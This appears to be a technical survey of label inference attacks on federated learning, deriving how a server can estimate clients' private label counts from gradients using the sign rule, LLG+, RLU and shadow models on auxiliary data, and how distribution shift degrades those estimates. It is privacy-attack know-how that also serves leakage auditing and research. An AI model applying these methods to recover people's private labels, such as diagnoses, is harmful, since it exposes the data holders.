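# Estimating private labels with auxiliary data and shadow models, and the effect of distribution shift

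## Shared training, private labels and the attacker's knowledge

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering that data in one place. Each party trains on its own examples and sends out only the resulting change to the model. That change depends on the examples' labels, such as the diagnosis attached to a scan, so someone who sees it can often estimate which labels a party holds and how many of each. The estimate usually improves if the attacker has its own labelled examples (auxiliary data) and runs a stand-in for the victim's model (a shadow model) on them. A company can use the same method to audit how much its own system leaks. In both cases, the result may depend on how closely the auxiliary data resembles the private data, which the attacker or auditor has never seen.

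### How the training works

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name, with mobile phones in mind. Training runs in rounds. A central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, or clients. Each client trains on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages what comes back, giving more weight to clients with more examples. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and returns the parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, the new shared model is

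$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

In FedSGD, the simplest version, each client computes one gradient, which gives the slope of the model's error with respect to every parameter, and takes one step against it. A server that knows the step size $\eta$ can recover the gradient from the client's new parameters as $(w_t - w_{t+1}^k)/\eta$, so it makes no difference to an attacker which of the two the client sends.

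In FedAvg, a client splits its $n_k$ examples into batches of size $B$ and passes over them $E$ times, so it takes $E n_k / B$ steps before sending its update. Every step after the first starts from an intermediate model that the server never sees, so the update is a sum of gradients from different models. FedAvg is attractive because it can train a model in fewer rounds than FedSGD. With handwritten digits spread at random over 100 clients, McMahan and colleagues needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy, but 20 rounds of FedAvg with five passes and batches of ten.

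In the original FedSGD, the gradient covers all of a client's data, but *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* (Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues, 2022) uses the name for an update from a single batch. Its FedAvg experiments cover ten batches.

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same people, such as a bank and a shop with common customers, and one party holds the labels. The attacker is typically one of the other parties, trying to learn the labels. *LEA* (2026) compares several attacks of this type.

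### Why labels are sensitive

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they noted that if a model takes its input as a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Labels can also reveal private text. A phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word uses the word the user typed as the label, so an attacker who recovers the labels recovers pieces of what the user wrote.

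In medicine, the label may be a diagnosis. Wainakh and colleagues give the example of hospitals, or patients' own devices, that jointly train a model to detect disease, where a leaked label might disclose what a patient has. Totals can also be sensitive, even when no individual is exposed. In *Whispers of Data*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a healthcare institution that infers how common a disease is, then stockpiles the medicine and manipulates the price. They also describe a retailer that infers the distribution of certain products and uses it to work out supply and demand. These are scenarios, not reported incidents.

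Knowing the labels also helps an attacker reconstruct the training examples. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker searches for inputs whose gradient matches the one the client sent. Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, observe that many of these attacks assume the labels are known. When Chen and Vikalo estimated the labels first and then searched only for the images, the reconstructions were closer to the originals.

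### What the attacker estimates, and how to score it

*GDBR* (2024) gives the example of a batch of 16 images, 10 of dogs and 6 of cats. An attacker may want only the list of classes present, dogs and cats. A more ambitious attacker wants the label counts, 10 and 6. Some attacks try to estimate the label proportions of the client's whole dataset. A single update may reflect only part of that dataset, and Ma and colleagues have their attacker follow one client over many rounds.

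Suppose the task has ten classes and the attacker guesses 9 dogs, 5 cats and 2 horses. Instance accuracy is the share of individual labels that the attacker gets right, counting repeats. Here it is 14 out of 16, or 0.875. Class accuracy, in the version Chen and Vikalo use, is the share of all classes whose presence or absence the attacker gets right. The attacker is wrong only about horses, so class accuracy is 9 out of 10, or 0.9.

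Class accuracy can overstate an attack's success because it also counts classes correctly marked absent. An attacker who named no classes would still score 0.8 on this batch, and 0.98 if the task had 100 classes. Instance accuracy can also overstate success, because guessing an even spread of labels gets many right in a large, balanced batch. Wainakh and colleagues therefore plot that guess beside their attack and treat only the accuracy above it as leakage. Their "attack success rate" equals instance accuracy when the attacker returns as many labels as the client used.

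For proportions the usual measure is the L1 distance, the sum over classes of the absolute difference between the true and the estimated share:

$$L_1 = \sum_j |p_j - \hat p_j| .$$

The L1 distance runs from 0 for a perfect estimate to 2 for an estimate that shares no class with the truth. In the dog-and-cat example, it is (1 + 1 + 2)/16, or 0.25. When the true and guessed labels are equal in number, instance accuracy is exactly $1 - L_1/2$, so an L1 distance of 0.1 means that the estimate puts 5% of the examples in the wrong class. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) uses the same distance to measure how far clients' class mixes lie from that of the whole population.

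Ma and colleagues also report three other distances, which are harder to interpret than L1. Kullback-Leibler divergence is asymmetric, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric, bounded version of it. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For classes with no natural order, such as types of clothing, "how far" may reflect little more than how someone numbered them.

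### What the attacker knows

In most of this work the attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the training protocol but tries to learn private facts from what it receives. Wainakh and colleagues also consider an eavesdropper on an unsecured connection and an intruder with partial control of a client's device. All of these attackers need to see one client's update separately. Secure aggregation prevents a server from doing so by showing it only the combined updates. If clients add noise for differential privacy, the server sees only a noisy version of each update.

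Wainakh and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- Gradients only. The attacker, perhaps an eavesdropper, has nothing but the numbers in the update.
- Gradients and the model. The attacker also has the architecture and the current parameters, as the server normally does. It can feed meaningless inputs (black images, white images, random pixels) through a copy of the model, give them labels of its choice, and see what gradients come out.
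- Gradients, model and auxiliary data. The attacker can do the same with real examples of the same classes. In the experiments it had ten batches of images per class.

Extra knowledge helped the attacker more on some tasks than on others. With untrained models and single-batch updates, an attacker with only the gradients recovered more than 96% of the labels on CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, but about 75% on celebrity photographs sorted into five hair colours. With auxiliary data, the attacker recovered more than 98% on all four datasets tested. An untrained model is close to the best case for the attacker, though, and all three variants of the attack work better early in training than late.

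The levels do not cover everything an attacker might need. Chen and Vikalo assume that the server also knows the batch size, the number of local passes and the learning rate. Ma and colleagues assume that clients keep even the size of their datasets secret, so the server has to estimate it first. This assumption fits poorly with the original FedAvg, where the server needs each client's dataset size, $n_k$, to compute the weighted average.

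### Where shadow models came from

Shadow models were introduced for a different attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) wanted to find out whether a given record, such as one patient's hospital stay, had been in a model's training data. They could only send inputs to the model and read the predicted probabilities. Models often behave differently on examples they trained on, but the researchers could not observe that difference directly in the target model because they did not know which records it had trained on.

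So they trained shadow models to imitate the target, using similar data and between 10 and 100 models per dataset in their main experiments. Because they knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, they could use these cases to train a separate classifier to predict whether a record was in a model's training data. They then applied that classifier to the target. *ML-Leaks* (2018) later used only one shadow model.

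Label inference still relies on shadow data for which the attacker knows the answer, but the answer is now the mix of classes rather than whether one record is present, so the attacker varies the labels in that data. A server already holds the shared model, so it has less to imitate. Wainakh and colleagues use a copy of the shared model as the shadow model, without training it further. Ma and colleagues train simulated clients, each on auxiliary data with a chosen label mix. *Fed-Listing* (2026), which attacks models for graph data, simulates federated training among several clients.

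The assumption that the attacker has data similar to the target's has survived these changes. *ML-Leaks* drew its shadow data from the same distribution as the target's data, and noted that most of the experiments by Shokri and colleagues did the same. *Fed-Listing* still gives its server auxiliary data with a similar distribution and the same classes.

Shokri and colleagues ran an early test of mismatched shadow data. Using records of places people had visited, they replaced some features of the shadow data with random values. Precision, the share of records flagged as members that really were members, fell from 0.678 with clean data to 0.666 with 10% noise and 0.613 with 20%. They took this as a sign of robustness, but guessing would give a precision of 0.5, so at 20% noise the attack had lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Random noise is also a doubtful substitute for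 data from another city or hospital, which would differ systematically.

### Client skew, label shift and feature shift

Papers on federated learning often use "heterogeneous" or "non-IID" for any difference in data, but this topic needs finer distinctions. For example, several hospitals might train a model to classify chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy.

Client skew is a difference between the hospitals. One has pneumonia in 80% of its scans and another in 10%. (Clients can also differ in what their scans look like.)

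Label shift occurs when the attacker's data and the victim's have different class proportions but the same distribution of images within each class. For a label $y$ and an image $x$, $p(y)$ differs and $p(x \mid y)$ does not. For example, half the scans in the attacker's public collection might show pneumonia, compared with 80% of the victim hospital's, while scans of each class look alike in both datasets.

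With feature shift, $p(x \mid y)$ differs. The public collection might have the same share of pneumonia cases as the hospital's data but consist of images of adults' lungs, while the hospital treats children.

Experiments usually create client skew artificially. McMahan and colleagues sorted digit images by label, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients had only two digits. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, replaced such all-or-nothing splits with an adjustable one. They draw each client's class mix $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions:

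$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p).$$

Here $p$ is the overall class mix and $\alpha$ sets the skew. Each client's mix approaches $p$ as $\alpha$ grows without limit, and a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

The same $\alpha$ can mean different amounts of skew in different papers, so comparing values is risky without checking how each paper splits its data. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) follows a common current practice and draws each client's class shares from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \mathbf{1})$, which has a parameter of $\alpha$ for every class. Hsu and colleagues, with ten equally common classes, use $\alpha/10$ for each. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a class's share of a client's data averages 10% under both conventions, but its standard deviation is about 12 percentage points in the newer one and 24 in the older. Chen and Vikalo instead divide each class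 among ten clients by a Dirichlet draw, so the clients differ in size as well as in class mix. Their clients hold only two or three classes each at $\alpha = 0.05$ and are much closer to balanced at $\alpha = 5$.

More important, $\alpha$ describes the clients' data, not the attacker's. How much the clients differ from one another does not determine how well the attacker's examples match theirs. However, if the auxiliary set stays balanced while the clients grow more skewed, the label shift between that set and any one client tends to grow. Chen and Vikalo in effect tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by keeping 100 auxiliary examples per class and lowering $\alpha$ from 5 to 0.05. Their instance accuracy stayed between 0.93 and 0.96. This is good evidence that their method copes with label shift, but it does not test feature shift, because lowering $\alpha$ does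 not change what the images within a class look like.

A difference in label mix is easy to confuse with a difference in features within each label. Ma and colleagues describe one of their settings as the latter, but they create it with a Dirichlet split, which changes only the label mix.

Wainakh and colleagues left to further research how much it matters whether the auxiliary data resembles the private data in content and class mix. They argued that auxiliary data is easy to get, since developers often train on public datasets before fine-tuning on their own data. That is plausible for standard image tasks. But McMahan and colleagues recommended federated learning for cases where private data is better than any available substitute, such as phone photos that look unlike those on Flickr and chat messages that read unlike Wikipedia. In those cases an attacker would probably have to work under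 feature shift.

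## What a gradient reveals about labels, and what it leaves unknown

Most label inference attacks work on the last layer of the model, where a short formula connects the gradient to the share of each class in the batch. Apart from those shares, the only term the server doesn't know is the model's average prediction on the private examples, which auxiliary data helps it estimate.

### From one example to a batch

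The last layer of a classifier produces a score $z_i$ for each class $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into predicted probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the correct class is $c$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j} .$$

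Now differentiate with respect to one score, $z_i$. The first term contributes $-1$ if $i$ is the correct class and 0 if it is not. The second contributes $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$. Writing the label as $y_i = 1$ for the correct class and $y_i = 0$ for all others (a one-hot label) gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i .$$

If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, the gradient for that class is $-0.3$. A wrong class with probability 0.2 has a gradient of $0.2$.

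For a batch of $B$ examples, training uses the average loss, so the gradient is an average too. The average of $p_i$ is the mean predicted probability for class $i$, written $\bar p_i$. The average of $y_i$ is the class's share of the batch, $N_i/B$, where $N_i$ is its label count. So

$$g_i = \bar p_i - \frac{N_i}{B} .$$

Clients send gradients for the model's parameters, not its scores, but the biases in the last layer have the same gradients as the scores. That layer computes $z_i = w_i \cdot a + b_i$, where $a$ is the list of activations (outputs) from the previous layer, $w_i$ the weights for class $i$ and $b_i$ the bias, a constant added to the score. Raising $b_i$ raises $z_i$ by the same amount, so the gradient for $b_i$ is also $g_i$. Gat and Sharif (2024), in *Harmful Bias*, built an attack that needs only these bias gradients, one number per class.

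The formula is exact for a single training step. Under FedAvg the model changes between steps, so Gat and Sharif treat the formula as an approximation that works if the learning rate is small enough. The formula also holds after averaging over clients if every client takes one plain step at the same learning rate. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) shows that the combined update then gives the gradient of all their examples pooled into one batch, so the label counts in the formula are those of the whole group.

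### The same number in the weights

Some attacks use the weight gradients instead. For a single example, the gradient for $w_i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,a$, which is the bias gradient multiplied by each activation in turn. For a batch it is

$$\nabla w_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} \left(p_i^{(k)} - y_i^{(k)}\right) a^{(k)} ,$$

where $k$ numbers the examples. Each example has its own activations, so $g_i$ no longer factors out exactly. Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, handle this by assuming that the activations add up to about the same total for every example. Adding up the entries of $\nabla w_i$ and dividing by that total then gives roughly $g_i$.

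Even without this assumption, a negative entry in $\nabla w_i$ proves that class $i$ is in the batch if the activations cannot be negative. Two common activation functions meet this condition, ReLU because it replaces negative values with zero and the sigmoid because its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If class $i$ were absent, $y_i^{(k)}$ would be 0 for every example, so every term in the sum would be zero or positive and no entry of $\nabla w_i$ could be negative.

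The proof fails when activations can be either positive or negative. Gat and Sharif tested Label Leakage from Gradients (LLG), the attack by Wainakh and colleagues, which adds up the weight gradients for each class. On a small untrained network with ReLU, LLG recovered 82% of the labels. With tanh, whose values run from $-1$ to 1, it recovered 37%, while the attack on the bias gradients stayed above 99%. On an untrained vision transformer, an image model whose activations can also be negative, LLG recovered about 2% and the bias attack 95%. LLG did poorly on these models because it used the weight gradients instead of the bias gradients, not because the models were safer.

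### The sign rule

For a single example, $p_i$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The gradient for the correct class is therefore negative and all the others are positive, so the one negative entry identifies the label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) introduced this rule, which found the right label in all 1,000 tests on each of three image datasets with randomly initialised networks. The rule's main limitation, also noted in the paper, is that the attacker needs a separate gradient for every example.

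Wainakh and colleagues extended the rule to batches. Since $\bar p_i$ cannot be negative, $g_i$ can be negative only if $N_i$ is above zero, so a class with a negative gradient must be in the batch. A class in the batch may still have a gradient that is zero or positive, because $g_i$ is negative only if the class's share of the batch is larger than the model's mean predicted probability for it.

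An invented batch of eight examples from three classes shows the difference:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label count | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the batch | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Mean predicted probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Gradient | −0.225 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The sign rule finds only class 1. Classes 2 and 3 are in the batch, but the model predicted them more often than they occurred, so their gradients are positive.

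The gradients in the last row add up to zero, as they always do, because the predicted probabilities and the shares each add up to 1. With two classes, such as pneumonia and healthy, the two bias gradients are therefore equal and opposite, so the sign rule can identify only one class even when the batch contains both.

The rule works best with many classes and small batches. Suppose an untrained model spreads its predictions evenly, giving each of $n$ classes a probability of $1/n$. The rule then finds every class that makes up more than $1/n$ of the batch. With 100 classes and a batch of 32, a class needs only one example to be found. With ten classes and a batch of 128, it needs at least 13. Wainakh and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on images of handwritten digits with an untrained network and batches of 2 to 128. No absent class had a negative gradient, but about 18% of the gradients for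 present classes were positive.

LLG can get a label wrong even when no class appears twice in the batch. Gat and Sharif write that it is guaranteed to recover every label in this case, and that several attacks on the images themselves rely on that guarantee. The guarantee holds if the model spreads its predictions evenly and there are more classes than examples, but not for a batch from Perifanis and Pavlidis. Their client held five sketches, one each of a line, a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. The triangle was a single diagonal stroke, and the model confidently classified it as a line. The predicted probabilities for "line" across the five sketches added up to slightly more than 1, so the gradient for "line" was positive, at 0.0049. The gradient for "sun", which was not in the batch, was 0.0038. An attacker who took the five lowest gradients would get four labels right and report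 a sun instead of a line.

The researchers made this case deliberately hard by picking, for each class, the sketch with the highest loss out of 128 candidates, and the model misclassified all five. The researchers did recover the full set of labels by also favouring classes with large weight gradients, but only when the coefficient on this second term was between about 0.0008 and 0.019. A large weight gradient can also mean that the model has confused two classes. Here it mistook the circle for a donut, and the two classes had almost identical values, although the batch contained no donut. An attacker who did not know the true labels would have had little basis for choosing a coefficient in that range.

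The sign rule also depends on one-hot labels. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) points to two common training techniques that do not use them. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, and mixup blends pairs of examples and their labels. With label smoothing, even an absent class has a small positive target. If the model gives that class a probability below the target, the gradient is negative, and an attacker using the sign rule would wrongly conclude that the class is present.

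### Searching for inputs and labels together

The sign rule was a response to an earlier gradient inversion attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), in which the attacker searches for the label along with the input. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from random noise $x'$ and a random label vector $y'$. They run these through the shared model, compute the resulting gradient $\nabla W'$, and measure its squared distance from the real gradient $\nabla W$:

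$$D = \lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W \rVert^2 .$$

They then change $x'$ and $y'$ in the direction that reduces $D$, and repeat. If the search succeeds, $x'$ is close to the private image and $y'$ is close to its label.

DLG needs no auxiliary data and no formula for the labels, but its search is slow and can fail. The search has to differentiate a gradient, so Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smoother sigmoid in their networks. Batches are harder because the examples give the same gradient in any order, and a batch of eight has 40,320 possible orders. Updating one dummy example at a time helped, but larger batches still needed more iterations.

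Zhao and colleagues compared DLG with the sign rule on single examples. DLG found the right label in 89.9% of trials on handwritten digits, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on photographs of faces, while the sign rule found it in every trial on all three. In one set of experiments by Wainakh and colleagues, DLG took 17.4 hours and the simplest version of LLG took 54 seconds.

However, DLG was sometimes more accurate than LLG. When Wainakh and colleagues attacked FedAvg updates throughout training, using digits and batches of eight, DLG recovered about 80% of the labels and beat every version of LLG for most of the run. One possible reason is that DLG does not need a separate estimate of the model's predictions. Its dummy inputs produce their own predictions, which change as the search adjusts the inputs and labels.

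Later attacks mostly settle the labels before searching for the images, so a mistake in the labels can be costly: Geng and colleagues found that image recovery failed if even one label in the batch was wrong. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the attacker the correct labels and still conclude that this kind of image reconstruction is improbable against modern, performance-optimised models, even with one image per batch. (They exclude attackers who have a model of what the private images typically look like.)

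A client can be safe from image reconstruction and still leak its labels. Perifanis and Pavlidis recovered all the labels for the batch of five sketches, but their reconstructed drawings were generic shapes with a higher pixel error than a blank canvas.

### The missing quantity

Rearranging the batch formula gives the label count directly:

$$N_i = B\,(\bar p_i - g_i) .$$

The server has the model, $g_i$ from the update, and usually $B$, but it would need the private inputs to compute $\bar p_i$. In the batch of eight, an attacker who knew the mean predictions exactly would get the true counts, $8 \times (0.40 + 0.225) = 5$, $8 \times (0.35 - 0.10) = 2$ and $8 \times (0.25 - 0.125) = 1$.

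An attacker who doesn't know the mean predictions can't tell which of several very different batches produced the bias gradients. The same three gradients would result from eight examples of class 1 and none of the others, with mean predictions of 0.775, 0.10 and 0.125, or from counts of 2, 3 and 3, with mean predictions of 0.025, 0.475 and 0.50. The attacker can be sure only that class 1 has at least two examples, because $\bar p_1$ cannot be negative and the count must therefore be at least $8 \times 0.225 = 1.8$.

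The simplest option for an attacker without auxiliary data is to assume that an untrained model spreads its predictions evenly. With 100 classes, each then gets a mean prediction of about 0.01, which Gat and Sharif treat as zero. With batches of 128 from CIFAR-100, their attack recovered more than 99% of the labels from three untrained networks. It recovered only 33% from a fourth untrained network, ResNet32, which put most of its probability on a few classes. ResNet32's predictions had an entropy (a measure of how spread out they are) of 0.89 bits, compared with 6.64 bits for an even spread over 100 classes and 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

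For trained models, Gat and Sharif assume that almost all the probability a class receives comes from its own examples. If the model gives those examples an average probability of $v_i$, then $\bar p_i \approx v_i N_i / B$, and the attacker has to estimate only $v_i$. They tried a single value for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image dataset. Against a trained EfficientNetB0 network, the attack recovered 78% of the labels with a value of 0.5, 86% with 0.7 and 77% with 0.9. The network's true average was 0.63. A rough guess works fairly well here, but a bad one lowers recovery by about eight percentage points.

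The attacker can also try to estimate the predictions from the update itself. *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* describes one such attack, which recovers label counts. The attack approximates the activations from the last layer's gradients, computes the predictions they would produce, and solves a set of linear equations for the labels. According to Chen and Vikalo, its accuracy drops sharply as the model improves.

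Geng and colleagues estimate the predictions by feeding dummy data through the network. Real auxiliary examples should give better estimates, because a model's response to random pixels may not resemble its response to photographs or X-rays. The improvement depends on how similarly the model responds to the auxiliary and private examples.

### How an error in the estimate changes the count

Suppose the attacker estimates the mean prediction as $\hat p_i$ and calculates $\hat N_i = B(\hat p_i - g_i)$. Subtracting the true count removes the gradient:

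$$\hat N_i - N_i = B\,(\hat p_i - \bar p_i) .$$

The error in a class's count is the batch size times the error in its estimated mean prediction.

In the batch of eight, suppose that auxiliary data gives estimates of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, when the true values are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the mean prediction | +0.12 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Error in the count | +0.96 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
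| Estimated count | 5.96 | 1.44 | 0.60 |
| Rounded count | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| True count | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The attacker counts one example from class 2 as class 1 and gets seven of the eight labels right. Rounding gives the correct count when the error in the mean prediction is smaller than $1/(2B)$, or 0.0625 here, so the count for class 3 is correct. In a batch of 128 the margin is only 0.004, so exact counts are much harder to obtain.

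Dividing the error rule by $B$ shows that the error in a class's share of the batch equals the error in its mean prediction, whatever the batch size. Before rounding, the L1 distance between the true and estimated label proportions therefore equals the L1 distance between the true and estimated mean predictions, which is 0.24 in this example.

Larger batches reduce errors due to chance but not those due to distribution shift. Even if the auxiliary and private examples come from the same distribution, their average predictions will differ by chance. For independent examples, the private batch's contribution to this difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$, so the estimated proportions tend to improve as the batch grows. But if the model responds differently to the auxiliary images, for instance because they come from another hospital's scanner, the resulting gap stays the same size.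 An error of 0.05 in the mean prediction then shifts the count by 0.4 examples in a batch of eight and by 6.4 in a batch of 128.

Label shift is a further difficulty because the mean prediction depends on the labels that the attacker is trying to find. A trained model gives pneumonia a higher average probability on a batch that is mostly pneumonia than on a balanced one. An attacker who averages the predictions over a balanced auxiliary set will therefore get the wrong $\hat p_i$, even without feature shift. The attacker can avoid this error by measuring the model's predictions separately for each class and solving for the mix of classes that fits the gradient, but with a well-trained model this calculation can amplify small errors.

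## Running a copy of the shared model on auxiliary data

The simplest shadow model is an unaltered copy of the shared model. The server runs the copy on auxiliary examples whose labels it knows, and records the predictions or gradients. Attacks of this type differ mainly in how they summarise the results. Some average the predictions over all the auxiliary data, while others keep separate averages for each class or each pair of classes.

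### LLG+: impact and offset

LLG+ is the version of Label Leakage from Gradients that Wainakh and colleagues designed for attackers with auxiliary data. It starts from $G_i$, the sum of the last layer's weight gradients for class $i$. If the activations add up to the same total $A$ for every example, $G_i$ is $A$ times the bias gradient:

$$G_i = A\left(\bar p_i - \frac{N_i}{B}\right) = m N_i + s_i, \qquad m = -\frac{A}{B}, \qquad s_i = A\,\bar p_i .$$

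The impact $m$ is the change in $G_i$ caused by one example with label $i$, and is the same for every class. The offset $s_i$ is the upward shift caused by the probability that the model gives to class $i$. An attacker who knows both can solve for the label count $N_i$.

To estimate the impact, the attacker fills batches with auxiliary examples of a single class and runs each batch through the copy. The attacker divides $G_i$ by $B$ for each batch of class $i$, averages the results over all classes, and multiplies by $1 + 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Wainakh and colleagues found this factor by experiment, and algebra supports it. An untrained model gives class $i$ a probability of about $1/K$ even in a batch full of class $i$, so $G_i$ is $-A(1 - 1/K)$ instead of $-A$. Multiplying by $1 + 1/K$ gives $-A(1 - 1/K^2)$, which is within 1% of the right value for ten classes.

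To estimate the offset of class $i$, the attacker averages $G_i$ over batches filled with each of the other classes. No example in these batches has label $i$, so $G_i$ comes entirely from the probability that the model wrongly assigns to class $i$.

The attacker then builds a list of labels:

1. For every class with a negative $G_i$, add one label to the list and subtract $m$ from $G_i$. Since $m$ is negative, this raises $G_i$.
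2. Subtract the estimated offset from each $G_i$.
3. Find the class with the lowest $G_i$, add one label and subtract $m$. Repeat until the list is as long as the batch.

The batch of eight from the previous section, with label counts of 5, 2 and 1, shows how this works. For simplicity, let $A = 1$, so $G_i$ equals the bias gradient. Suppose the auxiliary data gives an impact of −0.092 and offsets of 0.225, 0.35 and 0.25.

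| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.225 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| After step 1 | −0.133 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| After step 2 | −0.358 | −0.250 | −0.125 |

Step 1 adds one label of class 1. Step 3 adds labels of classes 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1, in that order, which gives the correct counts. The estimated impact is weaker than $-A/B = -0.125$ because this model has already learned a little. An extra example of class 1 also raises the mean prediction for class 1, which cancels part of its effect on the gradient.

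### How well LLG+ worked

Wainakh and colleagues tested LLG+ on uneven batches, with half the examples from one class and a quarter from another. On untrained models, its success rate stayed above 98% for single batches of up to 128 examples. After subtracting the offsets, they found a correlation of more than 0.99 in absolute value between label counts and gradients on handwritten digits. Accuracy was slightly lower on ResNet20, a deeper network, for batches of more than two examples.

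When clients trained on ten batches before sending an update, success rates for the three LLG variants fell to between 55% and 90%. LLG+ was the best attack on CIFAR-100 and the celebrity photographs, but on two sets of digit images it did worse than both DLG and the LLG variant that uses meaningless images in place of real ones. The server measures the impact and offsets on the model that the client started from, while nine of the ten gradients come from later models, so measuring the starting model more accurately may not help much.

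Training the shared model also made the attack harder. In one experiment, 750 clients held 80 digits each and computed each update from a single batch of eight. As the model neared 93% accuracy, LLG+ still recovered more than 60% of the labels, compared with about 32% for guessing. The variant that uses only the gradients also stayed above 60%, so the attacker did not need auxiliary data to beat guessing by a wide margin.

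### A table of average predictions

LLG+ uses one impact for all classes and one offset per class. This loses information about which classes the model confuses. If the model often mistakes cats for dogs but rarely mistakes trucks for dogs, the offset for dogs should be larger in a batch with many cats than in one with many trucks.

Chen and Vikalo keep this information in their attack, Recovering Labels from Local Updates (RLU). They estimate an average-prediction table $S$, in which row $n$ gives the model's average predicted probabilities on examples of class $n$. The entry $S_{n,j}$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ when the correct class is $n$. Here is a table that fits the batch of eight:

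| Correct class | Predicted class 1 | Predicted class 2 | Predicted class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The offsets in the LLG+ example are averages from this table. For class 1, the offset is the average of 0.25 and 0.20, the probabilities that the model gives to class 1 on examples of the other two classes.

Let $q_n = N_n/B$ be the share of class $n$ in the private batch. The mean prediction for class $j$ is an average of column $j$, weighted by these shares:

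$$\bar p_j = \sum_n q_n S_{n,j} .$$

In the example, the mean prediction for class 1 is $0.625 \times 0.50 + 0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.125 \times 0.20 = 0.40$. Substituting this sum into the gradient formula $g_j = \bar p_j - q_j$ and changing the signs gives one equation for each class:

$$-g_j = (1 - S_{j,j})\,q_j - \sum_{n \neq j} S_{n,j}\, q_n .$$

The server can calculate the left side by dividing the change in the bias by the learning rate. It estimates $S$ with the copy of the model, so only the label proportions $q$ remain unknown. (In their description of the coefficients, Chen and Vikalo swap the two indices of $S$ in the second term, but the order shown here follows from their own formula for the update.) For the batch of eight, the equations are

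$$\begin{aligned}
0.225 &= 0.50\,q_1 - 0.25\,q_2 - 0.20\,q_3 \\
-0.100 &= -0.30\,q_1 + 0.55\,q_2 - 0.40\,q_3 \\
-0.125 &= -0.20\,q_1 - 0.30\,q_2 + 0.60\,q_3 .
\end{aligned}$$

These three equations are not enough to find three unknowns, because each row of $S$ adds up to 1. The equations therefore add up to $0 = 0$, and any two imply the third. Label counts of 6.05, 3.30 and 2.00 would fit the gradient just as well as the true counts of 5, 2 and 1, but they add up to 11.35 instead of 8. The missing condition is that the proportions must add up to 1.

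In practice, no set of proportions fits exactly, because the auxiliary data gives only an estimate of $S$ and the private examples differ from their class averages. RLU therefore uses the non-negative proportions that add up to 1 and minimise the total squared error in the equations. Multiplying these proportions by $B$ and rounding gives the label counts.

### Two averages for each class

An attacker can avoid the system of equations by keeping less detail. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Posterior Probability-based Label Recovery Attack in Federated Learning*, use only two numbers for each class. One, $p_j^+$, is the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ on examples of class $j$. The other, $p_j^-$, is the average on all other examples. The gradient is then approximately

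$$g_j = \frac{N_j}{B}\,(p_j^+ - 1) + \left(1 - \frac{N_j}{B}\right) p_j^- ,$$

and solving for the label count gives

$$N_j = B\,\frac{p_j^- - g_j}{1 + p_j^- - p_j^+} .$$

The method is simpler than RLU, but $p_j^-$ depends on the mix of the other classes in the auxiliary data, which may differ from the mix in the private batch. The next table shows the effect on the batch of eight, assuming that the auxiliary data is balanced and the model responds to each class in the same way in both datasets.

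| What the attacker measures | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average prediction over all auxiliary data | 4.33 | 2.27 | 1.40 |
| Two averages per class | 4.97 | 2.22 | 1.18 |
| Full table $S$ | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

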